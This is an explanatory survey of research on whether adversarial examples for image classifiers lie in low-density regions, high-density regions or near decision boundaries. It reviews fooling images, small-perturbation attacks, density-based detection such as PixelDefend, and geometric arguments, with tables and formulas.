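# Where adversarial examples lie in input space: low density, high density, or near the decision boundary

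## What the question asks: density, distance and two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network labelled them as ostriches. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced a different kind of failure. They evolved pictures that look to a person like static or repeated shapes, and a network labelled them as starfish or baseballs with over 99% confidence.

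Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, leave open whether the weakness comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and the way data are distributed, or from the design of neural networks. Part of the disagreement is about whether adversarial examples lie where real data almost never occur, near the decision boundary (where the classifier switches from one class to another), or among ordinary data. We need some geometry to see what these claims mean and which of them conflict.

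### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel if the image is grey and three for each pixel if it is in colour. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Two images are close when their numbers differ little. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The space contains every possible grey image of that size, including every photograph and a far larger number of images that look like static.

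A classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to every point in input space, even points that are only noise. These labels divide the space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, and an input's distance from it is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

Most classifiers also output a probability for each label, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence. A classifier can be confident about an input near the boundary, because confidence can climb steeply just past it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of handwritten digits by a quarter of their range, which leaves the digits easy to read. One network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

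Three image collections come up again and again in this literature:

- MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats and trucks.
- ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs; most experiments use a contest version with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

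### Density, support and the data manifold

The data density at an input x, written p(x), is the probability that an image drawn from the source of the training data lands in a small patch of input space around x, divided by the patch's volume, in the limit as the patch shrinks to x. The support is the set of inputs that the source can produce.

Nobody knows the density or support of real photographs, but researchers can choose both for artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. The support is exactly the two surfaces, and the density is uniform over each.

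Density is defined at a point and probability over a set of points, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Let E be the error set, which contains all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues consider both μ(E), the probability that a random data point falls in E, and d(E), the average distance from a data point to the nearest member of E. In their terms, adversarial examples are surprising because both quantities can be small at once, so that a classifier hardly ever errs on random data, yet an error lies close to nearly every data point. On the spheres, errors are extremely rare because E is tiny, but the density at each error is the same as at any other point of that sphere. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", the phrase could therefore mean either a small set or a set in a low-density region, and only the second meaning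 is a claim about density.

For natural images, most researchers work with the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Random pixels almost never form a picture, while changing the brightness or contrast of a real photograph can produce many nearby images that are also realistic. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of this surface in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. On a surface of dimension d, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, so d can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. They checked the method on computer-generated dog pictures with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. The ranges below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

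| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated manifold dimension | Directions leading off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | about 770 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | about 3,050 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | about 150,500 |

The last column is the codimension, the input dimension minus the manifold dimension. It is central to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) because it counts the independent directions in which an attacker can move off the manifold. The estimates do not prove that photographs lie on a manifold, and Pope and colleagues themselves call that hypothesis controversial.

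Density is also harder to define on a thin surface. The usual definition divides by volume, which is impossible for a surface that, like an ideal sheet of paper, has area but no volume. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) therefore defines density relative to size measured along the manifold. If the data lay exactly on the surface, any point off it would be outside the support, however close it was. Real data are presumably a little more spread out, but a very small step can still take an image from high density to almost none.

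### Two kinds of adversarial example

A small-perturbation adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed enough to alter the prediction but too slightly to alter its true class. A garbage image is an input unlike any training data that the classifier still labels with high confidence. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count both as adversarial examples. For the first kind, they require high confidence before and after the change but do not require the change to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) likewise treats the idea that the change must be invisible as a common misunderstanding of the term.

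*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) is less consistent. It defines an adversarial image as a legitimate image plus a perturbation that carries it across the decision boundary, but its taxonomy also includes garbage images, many of which started as random noise rather than as legitimate images.

The distinction matters because each definition settles half of the location question in advance. An adversarial example defined as a small perturbation that changes the prediction must lie near the decision boundary. The prediction changes somewhere on the straight line between the original and the altered image, so the altered image can be no farther from the boundary than the length of the perturbation. The definition doesn't determine the density around the example, because a small perturbation may keep the image among the data or move it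 away from them.

Garbage images, by contrast, are defined as unlike any training data, which almost implies that they have low density. The implication isn't strict because a training set is only a sample, and the source may produce things that the sample missed. The definition leaves open how far the images are from the decision boundary. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that theirs lie far from it, deep inside a class region that may be much larger than the part the training images occupy. They illustrate this interpretation with a diagram but did not measure any distances.

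### Two questions, four combinations

We can describe where an adversarial example lies by how dense the data are at that point and by how far the point is from the decision boundary. The literature often treats these descriptions as competitors. A survey of explanations, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), lists low-probability pockets, closeness to the boundary and distance from the data manifold as separate hypotheses. But *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which others cite for the boundary view, describes a situation in which all three could hold together. The boundary separates the classes cleanly where it cuts the data surface, but it also extends beyond the surface, where it can tilt and run close to the data. A short push off the surface then both leaves the data and crosses the boundary.

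Tanay and Griffin also built a case with no adversarial examples, which covers the remaining combination. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise, so the smallest change that brings an image to its boundary is turning the whole right half grey. A person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

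| | Near the decision boundary | Far from the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| High data density | An error on one of the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a short step along the surface from a correctly classified point | An ordinary half-noise, half-black image from the toy problem of Tanay and Griffin (correctly classified, so not adversarial) |
| Low data density | A photograph pushed slightly off the data manifold and over a boundary that runs alongside it | A garbage image of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues evolved |

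An adversarial example can lie both in a low-density region and near the decision boundary, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The conflict is between the low-density and high-density claims. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial examples commonly occur in low-density regions, which leaves open whether they are near the boundary or far from it.

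### Three formal definitions

What counts as an error also needs pinning down. Write h for the classifier, c for the true class, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, within some allowed distance of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare the new prediction with:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The prediction differs from the earlier prediction.
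- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The prediction is wrong for the altered input.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The prediction differs from the true class of the original.

Suppose a classifier is perfect, so that h equals c everywhere, and someone adds a little ink to a handwritten 1 with a small hook at the top until it really is a 7. The classifier correctly outputs 1 for the original image and 7 for the altered one. Under the prediction-change definition, the altered image is an adversarial example because the output changed. It is also one under the corrupted-instance definition, because 7 is not the original image's class. Under the error-region definition, neither this image nor any other input can be an adversarial example, because a perfect classifier makes no errors. Whether a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples therefore depends partly on the definition, and a theorem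 proved under one definition need not hold under another.

The three agree if the classifier was right about x and the change was too small to alter the true class. The definition of a small-perturbation example includes both conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge that these conditions nearly hold in practice when the classifier is accurate and the change is small.

When the conditions fail, the gap can be wide. Diochnos and colleagues study a problem in which inputs are random strings of bits, and both the true rule and the learned rule answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 4 bits and the learned rule on 100. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 bit flips on average, which makes it look very robust, but causing an error takes at most 5 on average. The attacker usually only has to set the true rule's 4 bits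 to 1, which makes the right answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason. In practice, however, there is usually no label for x′ to compare with, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Garbage images don't fit any of the three definitions well, because they need not have an original x, and c(x′) has no obvious value for an image that depicts nothing. Gal and Smith object on similar grounds to theories that assume every possible input, even a blank image, has a correct class.

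### The puzzle, and what hangs on it

In 2018, Gal and Smith described conflicting evidence about where adversarial examples lie. One hypothesis, which they take from Tanay and Griffin, places them near the decision boundary, but garbage images can lie far from it. Another, from Nguyen and colleagues, places them at low density, but the spheres experiment had found errors at high density, which should rule out the hypothesis as a general claim. Yet around the same time, Li had modelled the density of MNIST images and detected adversarial examples by rejecting inputs whose density fell below a threshold. It is not obvious why this worked if errors can occur at high density. Gal and Smith suspected that some further condition was involved, and their own proposal depends on what is built into a model and whether its uncertainty increases away from the data.

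The answer is directly useful for defence. A classifier that always picks a label will label even static. If adversarial examples always lie at low density, a system could estimate p(x) first and reject inputs whose estimate is too low, without any information about how the attack works. Nguyen and colleagues suggested something similar in 2014, though they thought the density models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's. If some adversarial examples instead lie at densities typical of ordinary images, no threshold can reject them without also rejecting ordinary images.

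That argument depends heavily on the word "always". Random errors might nearly always lie at low density, which could be good enough for everyday reliability. But an attacker can search for the exceptions instead of drawing inputs at random.

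## The low-density view, part one: garbage images that classifiers label with confidence

The low-density view holds that adversarial examples lie where real data almost never occur. Garbage images are its clearest support, since nobody would mistake them for training images. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a network labels with high confidence, hoping to get recognisable pictures, but they got static and repeating patterns.

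### Evolving images for a fixed network

The experiments used an evolutionary search against two trained networks, LeNet for MNIST and AlexNet for ImageNet. The search stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copied a random stored image, altered the copy at random and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaced that image.

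The images had two encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that starts out random and mutates independently, so the images look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, and evolution alters the network. One mutation can then change the whole image, and the results tend towards symmetry and repetition. The indirect encoding can also produce recognisable objects, and visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people pick the images they like best, had used it to evolve some.

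| Dataset and encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST, indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet, indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%. Images of static mostly failed to get high-confidence labels on ImageNet, though they reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

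The patterned images contain some features of the classes they are labeled as. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues infer that evolution only had to produce features that separate a class from the other classes, not everything a typical member has. Some of these features work on more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images they had evolved on GoogLeNet, a network with a different design.

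Adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own did not stop evolution from fooling networks on MNIST. The first retrained network was trained with 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh class, and each later network with 1,000 more, evolved against the one before it. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set, but evolution still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class. It had apparently learned the style of the indirect encoding rather than a general way to recognise images far from photographs.

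### Why confidence carries no information about density

Nguyen and colleagues explain their result by what these networks learn. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative model of the kind they have in mind learns p(x, y), the joint density of inputs and labels. The two are related by

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y) over all labels.

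The division removes all information about how common x is, so high confidence at very low density is mathematically ordinary. Suppose there are only two classes, and for some patch of static p(x, cat) is 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ and p(x, dog) is 10⁻⁹⁰³. Then p(cat | x) is 99.9%, even though both numbers are tiny.

A discriminative model divides the whole input space into classes, but the training images constrain only a small part of that space, so the class regions can extend far beyond the data. Nguyen and colleagues offered this explanation as their leading hypothesis but did not test it. They suggested using a model of p(x, y), which also yields p(x), to discount labels for inputs where p(x) is low.

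### Noise without evolution

Goodfellow and colleagues considered evolutionary search unnecessary for producing such images, except perhaps on ImageNet. They used the older name "rubbish class examples" for inputs that belong to no class. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever some digit got a probability above 50%. One network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes. Softmax regression, a linear model, erred on 59.8%, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks. To make a classifier predict a particular class on CIFAR-10, they took one step from the noise in the direction that raises that class's probability. This worked 75.3% of the time on average.

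One explanation for these confident errors is linearity. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in a given direction, so a linear model makes its most extreme predictions far from the data. Radial basis function networks, whose confidence depends on closeness to stored points, made no errors on the same noise, but they generalise poorly.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, the most common kind in this literature. A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. As an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on the score of class k is α(vₖ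 · x) + aₖ, with fixed slopes vₖ and offsets aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ · x eventually outscores every other class by a margin that grows linearly with α, so the network's confidence in it approaches 100%. This happens for almost every x, under a mild condition on the slopes.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The Gaussian noise above also goes outside that range, because about half of its values are negative and MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise within the valid range doesn't always get a confident label. When Hein and colleagues tried smoothed noise of this kind, an ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of only 46%, and a CIFAR-10 network 83%. But valid garbage images that get confident labels are easy to find, since a search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 raised both averages to 100%.

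Their remedy worked better than the extra class. Training a CIFAR-10 network for low confidence on random noise brought that confidence down to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, but a search near the noise still raised it to 98.5%. They then included the search in training, so that the network also learned to give low confidence on whatever the search found. Confidence on searched noise fell to 11.2%, and test error hardly changed. The remedy did not lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs in general, though. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects, average confidence was 76.4% with or without it.

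*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also revives the extra class. It proves that a suitably constructed one rules out arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes, because the extra class comes to dominate them far from the data.

### How large are the confident regions?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure how much of input space garbage images take up. They define a class's confident region as all valid images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise, repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the class's probability, and stop as soon as it passes 90%.

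They measure the size of the resulting cloud of samples by its participation ratio. Let λ₁, …, λ_D be the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Then

participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the ratio is k. If the variances in those k directions are unequal, the ratio is less than k. For example, if the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in each of nine others, the ratio is 324/90, or 3.6, although the samples vary in ten directions.

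| Classifier | Input dimension | Ratio, confident region | Ratio, natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

A different estimate of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 classes and at least 500 for the network's regions. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the region is all images that score above a threshold set at about twice the usual score of a real photograph. The region for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

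Salvatore and colleagues think this also explains small-perturbation examples. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of input space, then any photograph of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate the argument with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and has its centre at a random point of the unit cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

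where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 per dimension in expected squared distance, which makes 512 for CIFAR-10. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the point has to cross that whole gap, hence (D − d)/6. In the other d directions it starts about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

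They report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (For the radii they used, spread evenly between 6 and 30, the formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, so the 50 is apparently the simulated value.) Even 50 is too far for a small perturbation. A standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each value by up to 8/255, a squared distance of at most 3. The ellipsoid shows why a higher dimension brings a region closer, but not why imperceptible changes are enough to reach it.

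The evidence from real networks is better. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under that attack. As the ratio fell, the squared distance from noise to the confident region rose from near zero to about 600. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

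### What a search from noise can show

The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence than it looks. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, and the search stops at the first confident image. A million samples of unmodified noise, the same number used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A million samples in ImageNet's dimension would have a ratio of about 130,800. If the search moves only slightly from its starting noise, the ratio mostly describes that noise. Confident images lying in thin sheets throughout the space would give much the same ratio as confident images filling a solid block.

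The samples show that almost any noise image has images near it that the classifier confidently labels "cat", others it confidently labels "truck", and others "frog". We can't tell from them what share of the volume of input space each class takes up.

The comparison between networks is harder to dismiss, because every search began from the same kind of noise and the ratios still differed more than tenfold. But it is a correlation, and robustness could cause low dimension rather than result from it. A robust network's output changes slowly in every direction, so a search has to move further and change the noise more before it reaches 90%.

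An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), started from a training image from another class instead of noise. It searched for an image that the network would assign to the target class, but only within a random flat slice through the starting image. Two flat spaces generally meet once their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them, so the smallest slice that reliably contains a target image gives an estimate of the dimension of the target class's region. For every CIFAR-10 class, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% confidence, which puts the regions above 3,000 dimensions. Starting points from other distributions made no difference.

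So the regions seem to be enormous. Their link with robustness is less clear, because Fort and colleagues found that networks with *higher*-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and image corruptions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies. The two trends may be compatible, since the studies measure dimension differently and resisting random noise is different from resisting an attacker. Still, they make it hard to treat high dimension as a defect in itself.

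### Photographs altered beyond recognition

Garbage images can also be made by starting with a photograph and changing it as much as possible without losing its label. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for four ImageNet networks. In the main comparison, 44% to 94% of the altered images kept their label, depending on the network and the method, with average confidences between 67% and 96%, although they looked like meaningless noise. The other three networks gave the same label less than 4% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are spread widely through input space, not just near data points. Their method shows that such images can be found far from many photographs, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

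Like other garbage images, these fit none of the formal definitions of an adversarial example, because the classifier's prediction hasn't changed and still matches the original image's true class.

Borji (2026, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*) tested whether people fail to recognise these altered images. A CIFAR-10 network kept the right label at about 100% confidence for images up to a distance of 16 from the original. For comparison, two random noise images are about 23 apart. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

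Borji also tested out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, with thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images. Two detectors that use only the network's class scores caught none of the altered images, as one would expect if confidence carries no information about density. A third, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, caught all of them, but at most half on a vision transformer, a different type of network. When the attack also minimised the feature distance, detection fell from 100% to zero while nearly every image kept its label. A density threshold would apply the same idea to the input itself.

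### Far from the data, but not always from the boundary

Nguyen and colleagues pictured their images deep inside a class region. Hein and colleagues' argument supports this for inputs of unlimited size. Far out along almost any ray, the winning class's lead keeps growing while the slopes of the class scores stay fixed, so changing the label takes an ever larger change to the input. Confident errors therefore exist far from both the data and the boundary, though not with valid pixel values.

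Within the valid range, measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that, for standard networks, much confident noise is near the decision boundary even though it is far from every photograph. If a noise image is close to both an image the network confidently labels "cat" and one it confidently labels "dog", then those two images are close to each other, and a boundary runs between them. The evolved patterns may lie farther from the boundary, but their 99.99% confidence isn't enough to show that they do.

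Garbage images also don't show where small perturbations land. An attack of the size above moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by a distance of less than 2, and what lies within that distance depends on the classifier and the data around that photograph. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their distance measurement for the "truck" class starting from photographs and got slightly shorter distances than from noise. That suggests the wrong class is close, but it doesn't show whether the altered photograph is still among the data.

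Defences against one kind of image only partly carry over to the other. When Hein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on searched noise, its average confidence on adversarially altered test images fell from 100% to 63%, although it had not been trained on such images. Borji found no benefit in the other direction. A network trained against small perturbations, with 45% robust accuracy, still gave every heavily altered image the same label as before.

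## The low-density view, part two: small perturbations that leave the data

The low-density view is harder to believe for small perturbations than for static, because a photograph with an invisible change still looks like a photograph. But the view has covered small perturbations from the start. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the set of adversarial examples has extremely low probability, so test images almost never fall in it, but is also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so nearly every test image has an adversarial example close by. They added that they didn't know how often adversarial examples occur.

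### Errors like the rational numbers

"Dense" is a term from topology here and does not refer to data density. A set of numbers is dense if every number has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) are dense, yet a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero.

Tanay and Griffin turn the analogy into a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It labels irrational numbers correctly and swaps the labels of rational ones. It is never wrong on randomly drawn numbers, but every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

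Szegedy and colleagues observed something similar. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one small MNIST network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy provides no mechanism to explain why a network would learn a rule as strange as the one in their example. They note that Szegedy and colleagues only pointed to the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

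The analogy can't be literally true either. A network's class scores change continuously with the input, so whichever class has the highest score at a point also has the highest score throughout a small ball around it. Errors therefore fill regions with some volume, and every correctly classified image has a ball around it, possibly tiny, that contains no errors.

More importantly for where adversarial examples lie, the analogy doesn't involve low density. If the test numbers come from a uniform distribution, the density at a rational number is the same as at the irrational numbers next to it. As on the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the error set is tiny, but the density at each error is no lower than elsewhere.

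### An early dissent

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in a region of particularly low probability. They assumed that natural variation around each data point x is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so the density around x depends only on the distance from x. In d dimensions, this noise typically has length σ√d, so an adversarial perturbation of that length lands at the same density as an ordinary noisy copy of x.

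The errors are still extremely rare. To cause one, the noise has to move σ√d in one particular direction, which is √d standard deviations. If there are n directions in which a perturbation of this length succeeds, then

P(error) ≤ n · P(Z ≥ √d), where Z is a standard normal variable.

For MNIST, √d is 28, so the probability is negligible unless n is astronomically large.

Lyu and colleagues checked this kind of reasoning on linear MNIST classifiers, using the measured distances from images to the decision boundary. For the least regularised model, they predicted error rates of 12.1% under noise of size 0.1 and 25.5% under noise of size 0.3. The actual rates were 12.0% and 40.1%. The check supports a link between distance to the boundary and errors under noise, but it doesn't test the assumption that real images vary equally in every direction, which their conclusion about density depends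 on.

They had doubts about it themselves. If data lie on a thin surface, they note, a slight change can always leave it, and the number analogy becomes almost literally true with the roles reversed: natural images are the rational numbers and adversarial examples the irrational ones. (They credit the analogy to Goodfellow and colleagues, but it comes from Szegedy and colleagues.)

### Why a tiny step can be a large fall in density

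Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in a few wide directions and 0.01 in all the others. The log-density at a point is a constant minus ½ Σ (xᵢ/σᵢ)², where xᵢ is the point's position in direction i and σᵢ is the standard deviation in that direction. Compare two steps of length 0.1:

- From 0 to 0.1 in a thin direction, the log-density falls by ½ (0.1/0.01)² = 50 nats.
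- From 1 to 1.1 in a wide direction, it falls by ½ (1.1² − 1²), or about 0.1 nats.

One nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, so the step in the thin direction divides the density by about 5 × 10²¹, while the step in the wide direction reduces it by 10%.

The same step can be spread evenly over 100 thin directions. It then moves the point by only 0.01 in each, which is one standard deviation and so not unusual in any one direction, but it still lowers the log density by 50 nats.

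A fall of 50 nats may be hard to detect, though, because ordinary data points are also off-centre in thin directions. With 3,000 thin directions, their log-densities have a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so many unaltered points have a lower density than many altered ones. Bigger perturbations are much easier to detect. The standard CIFAR-10 attack allows a squared length of up to 3, which would lower the log-density by about 15,000 nats if the whole perturbation lay in thin directions.

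Real images aren't Gaussian, and nobody knows how little they vary in the directions where they vary least. To find out whether small perturbations move images into regions of lower density, researchers need a model of that density.

### PixelDefend's measurements

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposes that adversarial examples lie largely in low-probability regions of the training distribution, and that classifiers fail there because they were not trained on images from those regions. It compares this to training a classifier on MNIST and testing it on photographs of house numbers. This could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same data lack training images from the same regions.

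To estimate density, they trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. This is a neural network that goes through an image row by row and predicts a probability for each value from the values before it. The density of the image X is the product of these predictions:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The model had no information about any classifier or attack. Song and colleagues then altered test images with random noise and four attacks, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and BIM takes several smaller ones. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The target was a ResNet, a common type of image network, with 92% accuracy.

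All five kinds of change lowered the images' likelihoods under the PixelCNN. Song and colleagues put the typical fall for adversarial inputs at several orders of magnitude, which is small when spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A thousandfold fall in density, for example, is about 7 nats for the whole image, or about 0.003 bits per value.

They turned the density into a statistical test by ranking each new image among the N training images:

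p-value = (1 + number of training images with density no higher than the new image's) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an input gets a p-value of 0.01 if its density matches or exceeds that of only 499 of them. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, all p-values are equally likely. The p-values of unaltered test images were close to uniform, but altered images had too many low ones. This was clearest for random noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes, and weaker but still significant for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The test detects only unusually low density, because an image with unusually high density gets a high p-value and passes.

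Song and colleagues also tried to counter the attacks by raising the density of the perturbed images. Their method, PixelDefend, goes through the image in the same order as the PixelCNN and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels of it. The classifier then labels the "purified" image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the ResNet and for VGG, another common type of network.

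| Change to the image (up to 8 levels) | ResNet | ResNet, purified | VGG | VGG, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 89% | 82% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| FGSM | 15% | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| BIM | 0% | 46% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 25% | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 78% | 0% | 79% |

The recovery is weaker evidence about density than it seems. Feature squeezing, a simpler defence that reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, uses no density model at all. It brought the ResNet to 75% on DeepFool and 78% on Carlini-Wagner, almost the same as PixelDefend. These two attacks make such small changes that many kinds of disturbance may undo them. PixelDefend did much better on the larger changes: feature squeezing reached only 20% on FGSM and 0% on BIM. (None of these attacks took PixelDefend into account, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner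 (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later got its accuracy down to 9% with one that did.)

Random noise moved images out of the training distribution about as clearly as the strongest attacks did, but lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only five percentage points. Low density alone is therefore not enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between noise and attacks to an inductive bias that many neural networks share, meaning a tendency to generalize to new inputs in similar ways.

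Their explanation of transfer also has to account for the direction of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. Perturbations made for one network and scaled up to a size of 0.1 gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If both kinds of change move images away from the data distribution, that movement alone can't explain the difference.

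### The codimension argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute adversarial examples to the number of directions that lead off the data. They model each class as a manifold of dimension k in a space of dimension d, surrounded by a tube of all points within distance ε of it. A classifier is robust if it labels the whole tube correctly. The tube has all d dimensions even though the manifold has only k, so a network can learn a boundary that classifies every point on the manifold correctly but cuts through the tube.

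Their main theorem is about how little of the tube the training data cover. Suppose a training method guarantees correct labels within a distance ε of each of n training points. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed copies of its training images, aims at something like this. If ε is small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, these balls cover at most the following share of the tube's volume:

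[π^(k/2) Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · n εᵏ / vol(M)

Here vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When the codimension d − k is large, the term in square brackets is close to (2π/(d−k))^(k/2). With a fixed number of training points, the share goes to zero as the codimension grows. Raising the codimension from 100 to 1,000 divides the bound by about 10 for a two-dimensional manifold and by about 77,000 for a ten-dimensional one.

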